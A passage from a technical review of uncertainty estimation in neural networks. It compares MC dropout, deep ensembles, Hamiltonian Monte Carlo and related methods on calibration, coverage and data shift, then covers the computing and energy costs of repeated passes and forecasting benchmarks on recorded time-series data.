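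In that test, the hyperbolic tangent networks had almost the same band at dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 once training had converged. This doesn't fit the simplest theory, since raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.2 in the one-weight example widens the band by a third.

### Shifted data (2019)

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested uncertainty estimates on data that differed from the training set. The tasks were classification problems, in which a network gives each possible label a probability. The main tests used photographs from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The team distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, including blurring, at five strengths each.

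The comparison included MC dropout with 128 passes, ensembles of ten networks, mean-field variational inference, and temperature scaling, which adjusts an ordinary network's confidence using a single number fitted to validation data. One of the measures was expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For example, if a network labels a group of images with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, the gap for that group is 0.20.

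On slightly distorted images, the methods had similarly low calibration errors. All of them got worse as the distortion increased, but ensembles worsened least, and dropout usually did better than temperature scaling. Doubling the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks did not help them under medium or strong distortion, so size alone does not explain the ensembles' lead. Ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit, although adding more, up to 50, still improved the results.

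Ovadia and colleagues also tried using dropout only in the last layer, which is faster. On distorted images, this did worse than a network with no uncertainty method.

The ranking had exceptions. On rotated and displaced handwritten digits, mean-field inference did best by a wide margin under strong shift, although it had the lowest accuracy on the original digits. It did so poorly on a set of 37 million advertising records that Ovadia and colleagues left it out of the published comparison. In the advertising data, they replaced category values at random. Once they had replaced more than 60% of the values, dropout overtook ensembles on the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities).

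In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, but they cite studies that question the size of the advantage. Ashukha and colleagues found in 2020 that common measures on data similar to the training data overstate the gains unless the comparison controls for calibration. Rahaman and Thiery found in 2021 that the advantage narrows once the ensemble's members are well calibrated, and Abe and colleagues reported in 2022 that much of the benefit is available with less computation.

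Calibration can account for part of the gain. For example, if four networks give a label a probability of 99% and a fifth gives it 1%, their average is 79%. Averaging here reduces the networks' overconfidence, which temperature scaling can also do on familiar data. Temperature scaling is less effective on shifted data, where Ovadia and colleagues found that its calibration error rose sharply.

### A reference posterior and its computing bill (2021)

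A good score doesn't show that a method is close to the exact posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) therefore ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on networks of practical size. To their knowledge, nobody had measured how well less computationally demanding methods matched the posterior in such networks.

The main network had 20 layers and learned from 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. Each draw of the weights took 70,248 steps, and every step needed a gradient over all the images. Three chains of 290 draws each, including 50 that they discarded from each chain, therefore required

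$$3 \times 290 \times 70{,}248 \approx 61 \text{ million}$$

runs through the training data. Ovadia and colleagues trained a similar 20-layer network with 200 runs through the data, so the bill was equivalent to about 300,000 ordinary training runs. Izmailov and colleagues spread the work over 512 of Google's TPUv3 processors and made clear that they were not proposing HMC for practical use.

Even this calculation may not have covered the whole posterior. The three chains agreed well on about 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10, but some individual weights had very different distributions in different chains, which means that the chains had explored different regions. The result is a good reference for predictions but is less reliable for the weights.

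On undistorted images and film reviews, HMC had better accuracy and log-likelihood than all the less computationally demanding methods in the comparison, including ensembles of 50 networks. The predictions of deep ensembles were about as close to HMC's as those of stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, and closer than those of mean-field inference. This supports Wilson and Izmailov's argument that ensembles approximate the Bayesian average. The comparisons of accuracy and robustness did not include MC dropout, so they don't measure how close its predictions are to HMC's.

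On distorted CIFAR-10 images, the order reversed and HMC did worst of the five methods. Under strong distortion, even a single ordinary network predicted better. HMC could still flag unfamiliar images. When Izmailov and colleagues mixed in photographs of house numbers, HMC gave a random house number lower confidence than a random familiar image about 88% of the time, against 85% for the ensemble. The results on distorted images show that a method can be close to the posterior and still predict badly after a shift, so its forecasts need to be tested even if it closely matches HMC.

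### Cold posteriors

*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), by Wenzel and colleagues, had already questioned the value of an accurate posterior. With a Markov chain method, they found that the Bayesian average predicted worse than a single trained network. Predictions improved a great deal when they sharpened the posterior with a temperature $T$ below 1:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

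Setting the temperature to $T = 0.5$ is equivalent to counting every observation, and the prior, twice. Tempering multiplies the variance of a Gaussian posterior by $T$, so a temperature of 0.25 halves every standard deviation. If the model and prior were right, tempering should not help on average.

Izmailov and colleagues traced most of this "cold posterior effect" to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. The effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off. On film reviews, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of the temperatures they tried. They suggest that a lower temperature may be reasonable with augmentation, because the altered copies add information that the usual likelihood doesn't account for.

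*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect using each factor in its title on its own, so augmentation is not the only possible cause. Curation here means discarding examples whose labels people disagree about, which leaves the data less noisy than the model assumes. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), curation explains only part of the effect, and the conditions that produce the effect have been hard to identify.

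*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a thesis that includes work by Yijie Zhang and three colleagues, gives a more general explanation. It proves that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the resulting posterior underfits, or fits the data less closely than it should. A demand forecaster who doesn't use altered copies could still see the effect if, for instance, the prior is too restrictive or the assumed noise level is too high. Tuning $T$ on validation data is a simple remedy, but the interval widths then depend partly on that tuning.

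### A gap in the data (2025)

In a December 2025 paper, Djupskås and colleagues tested the behaviour that the theory predicts between two clusters of data. They used a sine wave plus a random quadratic curve, with inputs between −1.3 and 1.3 but no training data between −0.5 and 0.5. They trained on 15, 50 or 150 points with a noise standard deviation of 0.05, and repeated the 50-point test with a standard deviation of 0.2.

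The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 rectifiers and a dropout rate of 0.15. The comparison models were a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights were sampled with a variant of HMC. Their 95% bands widened in the gap in the data and beyond its ends, while the dropout band stayed nearly constant. More noise widened the dropout band everywhere, but no more in the gap than elsewhere. In a two-dimensional test with 10,000 training points around an empty circle, the dropout network made large errors inside the circle, but its variance was the same there as outside.

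Networks trained from different random starts followed different curves in the gap in the data, though each had a similar, nearly constant band. When Djupskås and colleagues pooled the outputs of several such networks, the combined band widened in the gap. Pooling networks without dropout, which is in effect a deep ensemble, came even closer to the shape of the Bayesian bands. The missing uncertainty therefore came from the separate training runs, not from the dropout masks.

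Gal and Ghahramani did see a widening band in the carbon dioxide test, at similar dropout rates. Distance from the data may explain the difference. The spread of dropout's predictions grows with the size of the units' outputs. The outputs of rectifiers keep rising far beyond the last data point, but they need not rise inside a gap in the data or just past its edge.

The networks in this experiment were tiny, and larger ones might behave differently. The sampled network also used hyperbolic tangents instead of rectifiers, so the method of inference was not the only difference. Djupskås and colleagues tuned the settings once and used the same dropout rate throughout. For a given set of trained weights, a different rate mostly rescales the band, so tuning the rate alone probably wouldn't produce the missing bulge. The researchers advise caution in interpreting the dropout band but say that rejecting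 the method altogether would require further experiments.

### Where ensembles are overconfident

Deep ensembles can fail in the opposite way, by agreeing too closely. Grogan, Dutta and colleagues (2024) found an early sign of this in *Quantifying Model Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*. They trained networks with 963 weights to reproduce a known formula for turbulent flow from 80,000 noise-free examples. An ensemble of 40 had an average error of 0.0004, against 0.0012 for dropout and 0.0034 for variational inference, but in one region the ensemble was wrong by three of its own standard deviations. The dropout spread was much larger than the dropout network's errors. This fits Osband and colleagues' argument that dropout's spread need not shrink as data accumulate, although Grogan and colleagues expect less spread in networks with many more weights than data points.

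The crash-simulation study by Chavare (2026) found a similar contrast in a more practical setting. The task was to predict how far a point on a bumper moves during an impact, given the thickness of two steel parts. Both methods used the same network with 6 million weights and the same 85 training simulations. The dropout network learned its rates and made 50 passes, while the ensemble had ten members. Chavare compared bands of two standard deviations on either side of the mean, which should cover about 95% of outcomes:

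| | MC dropout, learned rates | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.50% | 2.89% |
| Coverage | 100% | 42.2% |
| Average band width | 13.75 mm | 7.65 mm |

Nine of the ten ensemble members converged to almost the same solution and had the same bias. In two of the five test simulations, the ensemble's band was less than 4 mm wide and covered only 5% and 6% of the time steps. In the other three, the tenth member, which had trained badly, widened the band to at least 10 mm and raised coverage to about 66%.

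The Winkler score suggests that the dropout band was better than the ensemble's, although a band can reach 100% coverage just by being too wide. Because no values fell outside the dropout band, its score equals its width, 13.75. The ensemble could match this only if its misses fell on average no more than about 0.26 mm outside its band, a small distance for a bumper that moves up to 185 mm.

The evidence for this result is thin because the coverage figures come from one point on the bumper in five test simulations. Each simulation supplied 101 time steps, but neighbouring steps have nearly the same error, so the 505 checks are far from independent. The designs also differed in only two variables, which limited the spread of the ensemble members' predictions. Chavare expects more varied designs to narrow the difference.

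### Where most of the calibration comes from

Calibration can also depend mainly on the noise estimate. In *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks*, Wager, Moustafa and colleagues (2026) used a material's chemical composition to predict the temperature at which it loses its permanent magnetism. The dropout network had a second output for the noise, as in Kendall and Gal's method. The table gives averages over ten random splits, and calibration error is the average gap between the intervals' stated and actual coverage.

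| Source of the interval | Calibration error | Typical standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout network, noise and spread combined | 0.039 | 123 K |
| Dropout network, noise output only | 0.055 | 117 K |
| Dropout network, spread between passes only | 0.256 | 36 K |
| Gaussian process | 0.099 | 159 K |
| Ensemble of random forests | 0.254 | 45 K |

The combined dropout interval was the best calibrated, but the spread between passes contributed only about 8% of its variance. A user who needs intervals only for familiar materials would lose little by running the network once and keeping the noise output. The dropout network was the least accurate model, with an average error of 96 K, compared with 79 K for the Gaussian process and 76 K for the forests.

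Wager and colleagues also checked whether discarding the most uncertain predictions reduced the average error of the rest. The forests did best in this test. Their intervals had poor coverage because they were much too narrow overall, but they were wider where the errors were larger. A forecaster could widen all such intervals by a common factor, but this would not fix a band that stays the same width across a gap in the data.

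### Stochastic activations (October 2026)

The most recent comparison comes from Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*. Their method keeps every unit, but in each pass a unit applies either its usual function $f$ or an alternative, with equal probability. They compared this method with MC dropout, ensembles of five networks, the Laplace approximation and several other methods on eight image data sets. Both MC dropout and their method used five passes.

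Deep ensembles had a lower calibration error than dropout on seven of the eight datasets. On MiniImageNet, the error was 0.039 for ensembles, 0.067 for dropout and 0.031 for stochastic activations. In seven tests of whether a method gives higher uncertainty on unfamiliar images, dropout came last in three and beat the ensembles in two, one with tissue samples and one with microscope images of brain tissue. The Laplace approximation was erratic. Its calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 0.090, against 0.011 for dropout, and on the tissue samples it was more confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones.

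The size of these differences may not be reliable. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues chose the alternative functions partly using CIFAR-10, which is also one of the test sets. They repeated some runs of their own method with three random seeds but don't report variation across seeds for the rival methods. Five passes are also few for a method that relies on averaging. Their own method's calibration error on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.026 with one pass to 0.009 with five and 0.007 with ten. Dropout might also have improved with more passes, and Ovadia and colleagues had used 128 for it.

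### How the methods rank

Most of these experiments put deep ensembles ahead of MC dropout, but the order depends on the test:

| Test | Measure | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted photographs (2019) | Calibration error | Ensemble |
| Advertising records, over 60% of categories replaced (2019) | Brier score | Dropout |
| Turbulence formula (2024) | Average error | Ensemble |
| Crash simulations (2026) | Coverage of 95% bands | Dropout |
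| Eight image data sets (2026) | Calibration error | Ensemble in seven |
| Unfamiliar images, seven tests (2026) | Separation from familiar images | Ensemble in five |

Ensembles work well when separate training runs give different predictions on unfamiliar inputs, as with photographs and Djupskås's pooled networks, but badly when every run makes the same mistake, as in the crash simulations. Dropout produces some spread even then, because its masks disturb the network whether or not the solutions agree. This improves coverage when the runs share a bias, but it can also make the spread too large where the network is accurate.

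The ranking of the remaining methods is less certain. Mean-field variational inference did very well on digits and poorly on larger or different problems, although these tests predate the IVON optimiser. Gillis and Trappenberg describe SWAG as well calibrated on familiar data but weak at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and report that MultiSWAG closes much of the gap to ensembles. HMC performs best on familiar data but needs too much computation to be practical, and it did worse than an ordinary network on distorted images.

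### What the tests leave open for data in time order

Nearly all of these experiments use shuffled data or data that have no order in time. Shuffling hourly electricity demand in the same way might put two o'clock and four o'clock in the training set and three o'clock the same afternoon in the test set. A forecaster in operation has only past data, so intervals that look well calibrated after a random split may be too narrow for the following week.

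The shifts in these tests also differ from many of those in a time series. Blurring a photograph of a dog changes the input but not the correct label. When the computer scientists left MacKay's building, energy use changed for the same weather and hour. The inputs were still familiar, so nothing in them would make dropout or an ensemble widen its intervals. The advertising test comes closest to a live data stream, because Ovadia and colleagues meant the replaced values to imitate categories that appear and disappear over time. They call this a coarse simulation, and it changes the inputs all at once instead of gradually.

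Misses in a time series often come in runs, which makes coverage harder to measure. With 1,000 independent forecasts, the standard error of a 95% coverage estimate is about 0.7 percentage points. If each hit or miss instead has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, and the correlation decays geometrically with distance, the 1,000 forecasts give only as much information as 53 independent ones. The standard error rises to about 3 points. A difference between two methods that would be clear with independent forecasts could easily be due to chance in a time series of the same length.

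A demand forecaster also sees the outcome of each forecast soon afterwards and can widen the intervals when misses become frequent. In the shift experiments, each method had to keep the settings it had learned from the original data. Temperature scaling failed on distorted images because it relied on old validation data. An adjustment based on the last day's errors might do much better when conditions change slowly, but none of these experiments tested one.

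## Timing measurements and the cost of repeated passes

Most uncertainty methods improve when they average over more passes or more networks, but each extra pass or network takes computing time. The added time depends mainly on how many passes the interval requires and how many the processor can run at once.

### Passes in sequence and in parallel

If one pass takes time $c$, $T$ passes run one after another take $Tc$. Running them as a batch can take much less time, because a single input often leaves most of the processor idle. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, which occupy 4 megabytes. To process one input, the processor has to fetch every weight from memory and multiply it once. On a graphics processor (GPU), the fetching usually takes longer than the multiplying. With 100 masked copies of the input, the GPU fetches the weights once and uses them 100 times,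 so extra copies add little time until the multiplying takes longer than the fetching. In a deep ensemble, each member has its own weights, so the GPU has to fetch a new set for every member.

A simple model captures the effect. Suppose the processor handles up to $B$ inputs together in time $c$, and $n$ forecasts are due at the same moment. With $T$ passes each, they take about

$$c \times \left\lceil \frac{nT}{B} \right\rceil$$

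where the brackets mean rounding up. With $c$ = 2 milliseconds and $B$ = 1,000, the times are:

| Forecasts due together | One pass each | 100 passes each | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 ms | 2 ms | 1 |
| 10 | 2 ms | 2 ms | 1 |
| 100 | 2 ms | 20 ms | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2 ms | 200 ms | 100 |

MC dropout therefore adds no time when there is one region to forecast, but takes 100 times as long as the plain network when there are 1,000, on the same hardware. Real processors fill up gradually, so measured times rise more smoothly than this.

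Parallel passes also need memory. All the passes of MC dropout share one set of weights, but each has its own activations, which are the outputs of the units. If the activations of one pass take up 10 megabytes, 100 parallel passes need 1 gigabyte, which a modern GPU has. If they take up 1 gigabyte, a GPU with 40 gigabytes needs at least three rounds to run all 100 passes. Training reaches this limit sooner than prediction because it has to keep each layer's activations to compute the gradient, while a program that only predicts can discard them once the next layer has used them.

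Some networks forecast one step ahead and take their own output as the next input. With $T$ passes, a forecast of $H$ steps then needs $T \times H$ evaluations. A six-hour forecast in quarter-hour steps has $H = 24$, so 50 passes require 1,200 evaluations, or 2.4 seconds at 2 milliseconds each. Parallel hardware can run the 50 paths side by side, but it can't start a step before the previous one has finished, so the forecast still takes at least 48 milliseconds. A network that outputs all 24 values at once needs only 50 evaluations.

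The 50 paths have to stay separate. Averaging the 50 outputs after every step and feeding back the mean would take the same amount of computation but lose the uncertainty that builds up along each path.

### How many passes a forecast needs

The masks are random, so a mean or standard deviation from $T$ passes differs from what infinitely many passes would give. Pim and Pryer (2026), in *Multi-Level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, give exact formulas for this error. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the outputs and $\mu_4$ the average fourth power of their distance from the mean. The sample mean $\bar{y}$ and the sample variance $V$ then have variances

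$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{T}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(V) = \frac{1}{T}\left(\mu_4 - \frac{T-3}{T-1}\,\sigma^4\right)$$

The error of the mean therefore falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$. For Gaussian outputs, $\mu_4 = 3\sigma^4$, so the second formula reduces to $2\sigma^4/(T-1)$ and the relative error of the variance is $\sqrt{2/(T-1)}$. Taking a square root halves a small relative error, which gives the earlier rule of about $1/\sqrt{2(T-1)}$ for the standard deviation.

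The error in an interval's endpoint combines the errors in the mean and standard deviation. The table gives typical errors for Gaussian outputs. The last two columns give the error in the upper end of a 95% interval, calculated either as the mean plus 1.96 standard deviations or by sorting the outputs and taking the 97.5th percentile.

| Passes | Error of the mean | Relative error of the standard deviation | Upper end, calculated | Upper end, read from sorted outputs |
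|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32σ | 24% | 0.56σ | too few outputs |
| 50 | 0.14σ | 10% | 0.24σ | 0.38σ |
| 100 | 0.10σ | 7% | 0.17σ | 0.27σ |
| 1,000 | 0.03σ | 2% | 0.05σ | 0.08σ |

Sorting the outputs avoids assuming a bell curve, but the result depends on very few of them. With 100 passes, only two or three outputs typically lie beyond each end of the interval. With ten passes, even the range from the lowest to the highest output covers only 82% of the distribution on average, and reaching 95% takes 39 passes. For Gaussian outputs, sorting needs about 2.4 times as many passes as the calculated interval for the same accuracy.

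Rare but large deviations further increase the number of passes needed. Suppose one unit causes nearly all of the spread and dropout deletes it in 5% of passes. With 50 passes, the estimated standard deviation has a relative error of about 29% instead of 10%. In about 8% of forecasts, none of the 50 passes deletes the unit, so the estimate excludes its effect.

A large noise term reduces the number of passes needed. In the magnetic-materials network of Wager and colleagues, the spread between passes supplied only about 8% of the predictive variance. Ten passes would be enough for that network, because the resulting 47% relative error in the between-pass variance puts the total standard deviation off by only about 2%.

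Classification studies also tend to find that a few passes suffice. In *UAT-LITE*, Hossain, Dipta and colleagues (2026) varied the number of passes from three to ten in a text classifier, along with another setting, and the calibration error stayed between 0.064 and 0.070. But this error is calculated from the average of the class probabilities, so it depends much less on the tails than a 95% interval does. Where epistemic uncertainty dominates, 50 to 100 passes are a more realistic minimum for a forecaster who needs the ends of the interval.

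More passes reduce only the sampling error. If dropout gives the same spread inside a gap in the data as outside it, as it did in the experiments of Djupskås and colleagues, 1,000 passes will estimate that spread more precisely but won't correct it.

### Measured running times

Three recent studies timed repeated passes, two of them on data-centre GPUs. Hossain and colleagues timed BERT, a language network with 110 million weights, and Sarhangzadeh and colleagues timed the image classifiers from their study of stochastic activations. In *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories*, Li, Ouermi and colleagues (2025) timed a network that predicts particle paths in a moving fluid.

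| Study and method | Processor | Work timed | Passes | Plain network | With uncertainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, UAT-LITE | A100 | One batch of 32 texts | 10 | 62.9 ms | 1,426.9 ms | 22.7 |
| Sarhangzadeh and colleagues, MC dropout | H100 | 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | 5 | 2.83 s | 13.66 s | 4.8 |
| Sarhangzadeh and colleagues, ensemble | H100 | 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | 5 | 2.83 s | 13.27 s | 4.7 |
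| Li and colleagues, MC dropout | Not stated | 225 particle paths | 50 | Not stated | Under 0.4 s | Unknown |

The highest ratio comes from UAT-LITE, which, unlike plain MC dropout, measures how much each word's representation varies between passes and reduces the influence of unstable words inside the network. It ran its ten passes one after another, which should take about ten times as long as one pass. Hossain and colleagues attribute the whole slowdown to the repeated passes, but each pass took 143 milliseconds instead of 63, so more than half of the slowdown must have another cause. The extra calculations inside the network are a likely one.

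The same paper reports much smaller ratios in a comparison of network sizes. UAT-LITE raised the time from 7 to 39 milliseconds for BERT, a ratio of 5.6, and from 26 to 134 milliseconds for a version of BERT with 335 million weights, a ratio of 5.2. The comparison does not list the number of passes, though the study used both five and ten. Hossain and colleagues note that the slowdown depends on the batch size, the text length and whether the passes run in sequence. They recommend the method for offline work or for selected difficult inputs, not for constant use where response time is critical.

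The CIFAR-10 ratios are close to the number of passes because the GPU was already processing many images at a time, probably 256, the batch size used in training. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues also timed their own method, which needs repeated passes too, with different values of $T$. The test set took 3.11 seconds with one pass, 7.06 with three, 11.06 with five and 20.99 with ten. A straight line fits these times almost perfectly:

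$$\text{time} \approx 1.1 + 2.0\,T \ \text{seconds}$$

The fixed 1.1 seconds probably covers loading the images and other work that does not depend on $T$. Each pass adds 2 seconds, with no sign of spare capacity.

In four tests that labelled every pixel of an image, five dropout passes took between 2.9 and 5.8 times as long as the plain network. The lowest ratio comes from aerial photographs of roads, where the plain run took only 1.5 seconds. If time also grows linearly with the number of passes there, about half of those 1.5 seconds was fixed overhead, which lowers the ratio.

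Dropout took 2% to 7% longer than the ensemble of five in all five tests, perhaps because it has to draw random masks. Such small differences may not be reliable, because the timings are not very consistent. The method of Sarhangzadeh and colleagues took 11.06 seconds with five passes in one table and 14.21 seconds in another, for what appears to be the same test.

For each path, the particle network predicts the position at about 49 later times. Each prediction depends only on the starting point and the time, so the program can evaluate all of them together instead of step by step. With 50 dropout samples for each of 225 paths, the program performs roughly 550,000 evaluations in under 0.4 seconds, or less than a microsecond each.

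Li and colleagues' program took longer to turn the samples into three-dimensional tubes than to run the passes. On a 32-core processor, building the tubes took 0.74 seconds for 100 paths of 50 steps and 1.22 seconds for 300 paths. Halving the number of passes would hardly have shortened the time needed to produce the picture.

### Time and energy on a microcontroller

A wearable heart monitor has far less computing power. *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints* (Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) tests MC dropout on a microcontroller with a 150-megahertz main processor and a small accelerator for neural networks. Two of the four researchers work for NXP, which makes the chip. The network screens electrocardiograms (ECGs), or electrical recordings of the heart, for signs of disease. A new ten-second recording arrives as each one ends, so the device has ten seconds to process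 each recording.

Ibrahim and colleagues placed dropout throughout the layers that extract features, not just near the output, so the passes can share very little work. The table uses 30 passes and compares the full network with a version a quarter as wide. The single-pass figures, the average power and the time on the accelerator were calculated from the published totals.

| Network and processor | Energy, one pass | Energy, 30 passes | Time, 30 passes | Average power |
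|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, main processor | 1.75 mJ | 52.5 mJ | 5.4 s | 5.3 mW |
| Narrow, accelerator | 0.13 mJ | 3.9 mJ | under 3 s | 0.4 mW |
| Full, main processor | 18.4 mJ | 551 mJ | 61 s | cannot keep up |
| Full, accelerator | 1.5 mJ | 44 mJ | about 3 s | 4.4 mW |

On the main processor, the full network falls another 51 seconds behind with every recording. Even 20 passes take 41 seconds, while a single pass takes about 2. The narrow network keeps up, but it uses a lot of power for a wearable device. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a wireless ECG patch that runs on 1 milliwatt in total, and the narrow network's 30 passes alone would need more than five times that. The accelerator reduces the narrow network's power use to 0.4 milliwatts.

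Ibrahim and colleagues measured one pass and multiplied by the number of passes, so the ratio of 30 is an assumption. Their figures also exclude the energy used to combine the outputs and to sense and transmit the signal.

Multiplying the measurement for one pass by the number of passes is probably accurate. *Intelligence per Iteration* (2026) tested this approach on looped models, which run the same layers repeatedly on one input. Predicting a whole run's energy use from that of one iteration gave a median error of 0.5% on a Jetson AGX, a small computer for robots and other devices, and at most 8% on any device. Looped models do not draw random masks as dropout passes do, but the repetition is otherwise similar.

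A faster processor may cut the time without cutting the energy. In the same tests, a data-centre GPU drew about seven times as much power as the Jetson AGX for about an eighth of the time, so the energy per run was nearly the same. The microcontroller's accelerator reduced both time and energy, presumably because it is built for this kind of arithmetic.

### When parallel passes take constant time

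Gal and Ghahramani's claim that parallel passes add no running time is plausible for small networks on an idle GPU. In *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*, Özdemir, Streit and colleagues (2026) used MC dropout in a network that reads one day of German electricity consumption and forecasts the next six hours in quarter-hour steps, outputting all 24 values at once. With two hidden layers of 128 units, the network has about 32,000 weights, so 100 passes require about 3.2 million multiplications. A data-centre GPU can perform trillions per second, so the arithmetic takes around a microsecond at most, typically less than the fixed delay in starting a calculation on the GPU.

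Özdemir and colleagues found indirect evidence that this network leaves hardware idle. When they split its dropout samples across several GPUs during training, efficiency fell sharply beyond four GPUs because the calculations were so quick that communication took up a large share of the total time.

Extra passes add running time when the processor is already busy. The GPU in the CIFAR-10 test had no idle capacity, so every extra pass took about as long as the one before. The same is true of a server that forecasts thousands of series at once or shares its GPU with other programs. Pim and Pryer call the passes a practical bottleneck in programs that use a network as a fast substitute for a simulation and repeatedly compute its uncertainty. Such programs can keep a processor fully occupied even though each network is small.

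Memory limits how many passes a large model can run at once. Özdemir and colleagues trained an image classifier with mean-field inference on GPUs with 40 gigabytes each. Sixteen draws of the weights for a batch of 1,024 images did not fit on one GPU, so they cut the batch to 256. With a weather model of more than 200 million weights, at most one input and two draws fit. Eight GPUs together ran 16 draws at about 80% efficiency. Prediction needs less memory than training, so a finished model could run more passes at once, but memory would still limit the number.

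Small devices cannot run the passes in parallel. One pass of the full ECG network needs 210 kilobytes of working memory, so thirty parallel passes would need about 6.3 megabytes, and the chip has only a few hundred kilobytes. The passes have to run one after another, so the total time grows in proportion to their number.

None of these studies timed a single forecast with both one pass and 100 parallel passes on an otherwise idle processor, which would test the claim directly. The particle network comes closest, but without a single-pass time, it shows only that many passes can be fast, not that they take no longer than one. Anyone planning to use MC dropout can make the same comparison in a few minutes on the hardware that will produce the forecasts, with the usual number of other jobs running.

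### The cost of refitting

When the data change, the forecaster has to update the weights as well, and here the methods differ more than they do at prediction time. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues measured the time for one run through the CIFAR-10 training images:

| Method | One run through the data | 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 40.1 s | 2.2 hours |
| MC dropout | 41.0 s | 2.3 hours |
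| Ensemble of five | 194.5 s | 10.8 hours |

The paper's text gives 164.5 seconds for the ensemble, but 194.5 is more plausible because it is closer to five times the plain network's time. MC dropout adds about 2% to the plain network's time, since it needs repeated passes only at prediction time.

In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani described the amount of computation required by earlier variational networks as "prohibitive". Methods that draw several sets of weights at every training step still require a lot of computation for large models. With two draws per step, the weather model of Özdemir and colleagues took about 40 hours on one GPU for a single run through four decades of data. Their small electricity network, with 16 dropout samples per step, took about 10 seconds for a run through five years.

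Training the particle network once took about 3.5 minutes on two consumer GPUs. SWAG needed another 15 seconds on one GPU, and an ensemble of 50 took about three hours. If the network were retrained on new data every hour, MC dropout would occupy the two GPUs for 6% of the time and an ensemble of five for 29%. The ensemble of 50 would not finish before the next update.

SWAG also has to draw new networks from its Gaussian after each update. Drawing 50 networks took between 0.03 and 0.7 seconds, depending on how many deviations SWAG used to describe the correlations between weights.

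Updating a network from its old weights usually takes fewer steps than training it from scratch, which shortens training for every method. The ratio of training times between methods stays the same, since an ensemble of five still has five networks to update. The members may also become more alike if they are all trained on the same recent data, so a forecaster who updates them this way should check that the intervals still cover enough outcomes. Separate computers could instead train all the members from scratch in about the time it takes to train one, because the runs do not exchange data, but the total amount of computing would stay the same.

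## Forecasting studies on recorded data

With recorded data, a researcher can train a network on earlier data, forecast a later period and check the prediction intervals against what happened. This keeps the data in time order, unlike most of the controlled experiments. The researcher can also time the forecasts in the same run, but few studies report these times.

### Running times in a benchmark of forecasting methods

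The survey by Besher and colleagues compares up to 16 models on three data sets. The tasks were to forecast monthly airline passenger numbers 12 months ahead, hourly road occupancy at 963 highway sensors around San Francisco 24 hours ahead, and daily COVID-19 cases in 11 Belgian provinces 30 days ahead. Every model ran on one Nvidia T4, a GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, and generated 100 sample paths. The MC dropout model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a kind of recurrent network, with dropout left on during prediction.

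These are some of the results on the traffic data, with both scores in thousandths:

| Method | Time to forecast | Coverage | CRPS | Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with residual intervals | 0.081 s | 97% | 9.9 | 158 |
| LSTM with MC dropout | 0.095 s | 91% | 8.5 | 153 |
| LSTM with quantile regression | 0.34 s | 93% | 7.7 | 97 |
| TimeGrad, a diffusion model | 16 s | 95% | 9.0 | 117 |
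| TimesFM-2.5, pretrained | 186 s | 92% | 9.8 | 132 |
| Chronos-2, pretrained | 661 s | 99% | 10.9 | 232 |
| PatchTST-FM, pretrained | 715 s | 98% | 18.1 | 243 |

The network's past errors determine the width of residual intervals. Quantile regression trains the network to output chosen percentiles directly. A diffusion model produces each forecast path by transforming random numbers in many small steps. The three pretrained models had learned from large collections of other time series, and Besher and colleagues used them without further training.

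MC dropout took only 14 milliseconds longer than residual intervals. It produced 100 values for each of 24 hours at 963 sensors, about 2.3 million in total, in 0.095 seconds. Its CRPS was third best of the 13 models tested on these data.

The two LSTMs ran in different software, so the 14 milliseconds don't cleanly measure the time that repeated passes add. Besher and colleagues wrote the dropout model directly in PyTorch and took the other from Darts, a forecasting library. On the two smaller data sets, the dropout model was faster, taking 0.046 seconds against 0.079 for the passenger data and 0.071 against 0.119 for the COVID-19 data. Repeated passes can't make a network faster, so software overhead must account for much of these times. The results still show that a small network can generate 100 sample paths in less than a tenth of a second on a modest GPU.

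Every method would meet its deadline on these data, since the slowest took 12 minutes and traffic observations arrive hourly. If the sensors reported every minute, the three pretrained models would be too slow on this hardware. If they reported every second, the diffusion model would also be too slow, but the dropout model would finish in 0.1 seconds.

### Coverage as low as 27%

The dropout intervals were much less reliable on the other two data sets. The table compares them with the residual intervals. The average errors are in occupancy rate, thousands of passengers and daily cases.

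| Data | Outcomes | Coverage, MC dropout | Coverage, residual intervals | Average error, MC dropout | Average error, residual intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 23,112 | 91% | 97% | 0.0107 | 0.0103 |
| Air passengers | 12 | 33% | 58% | 65.9 | 37.9 |
| COVID-19 | 330 | 27% | 99% | 152.9 | 97.0 |

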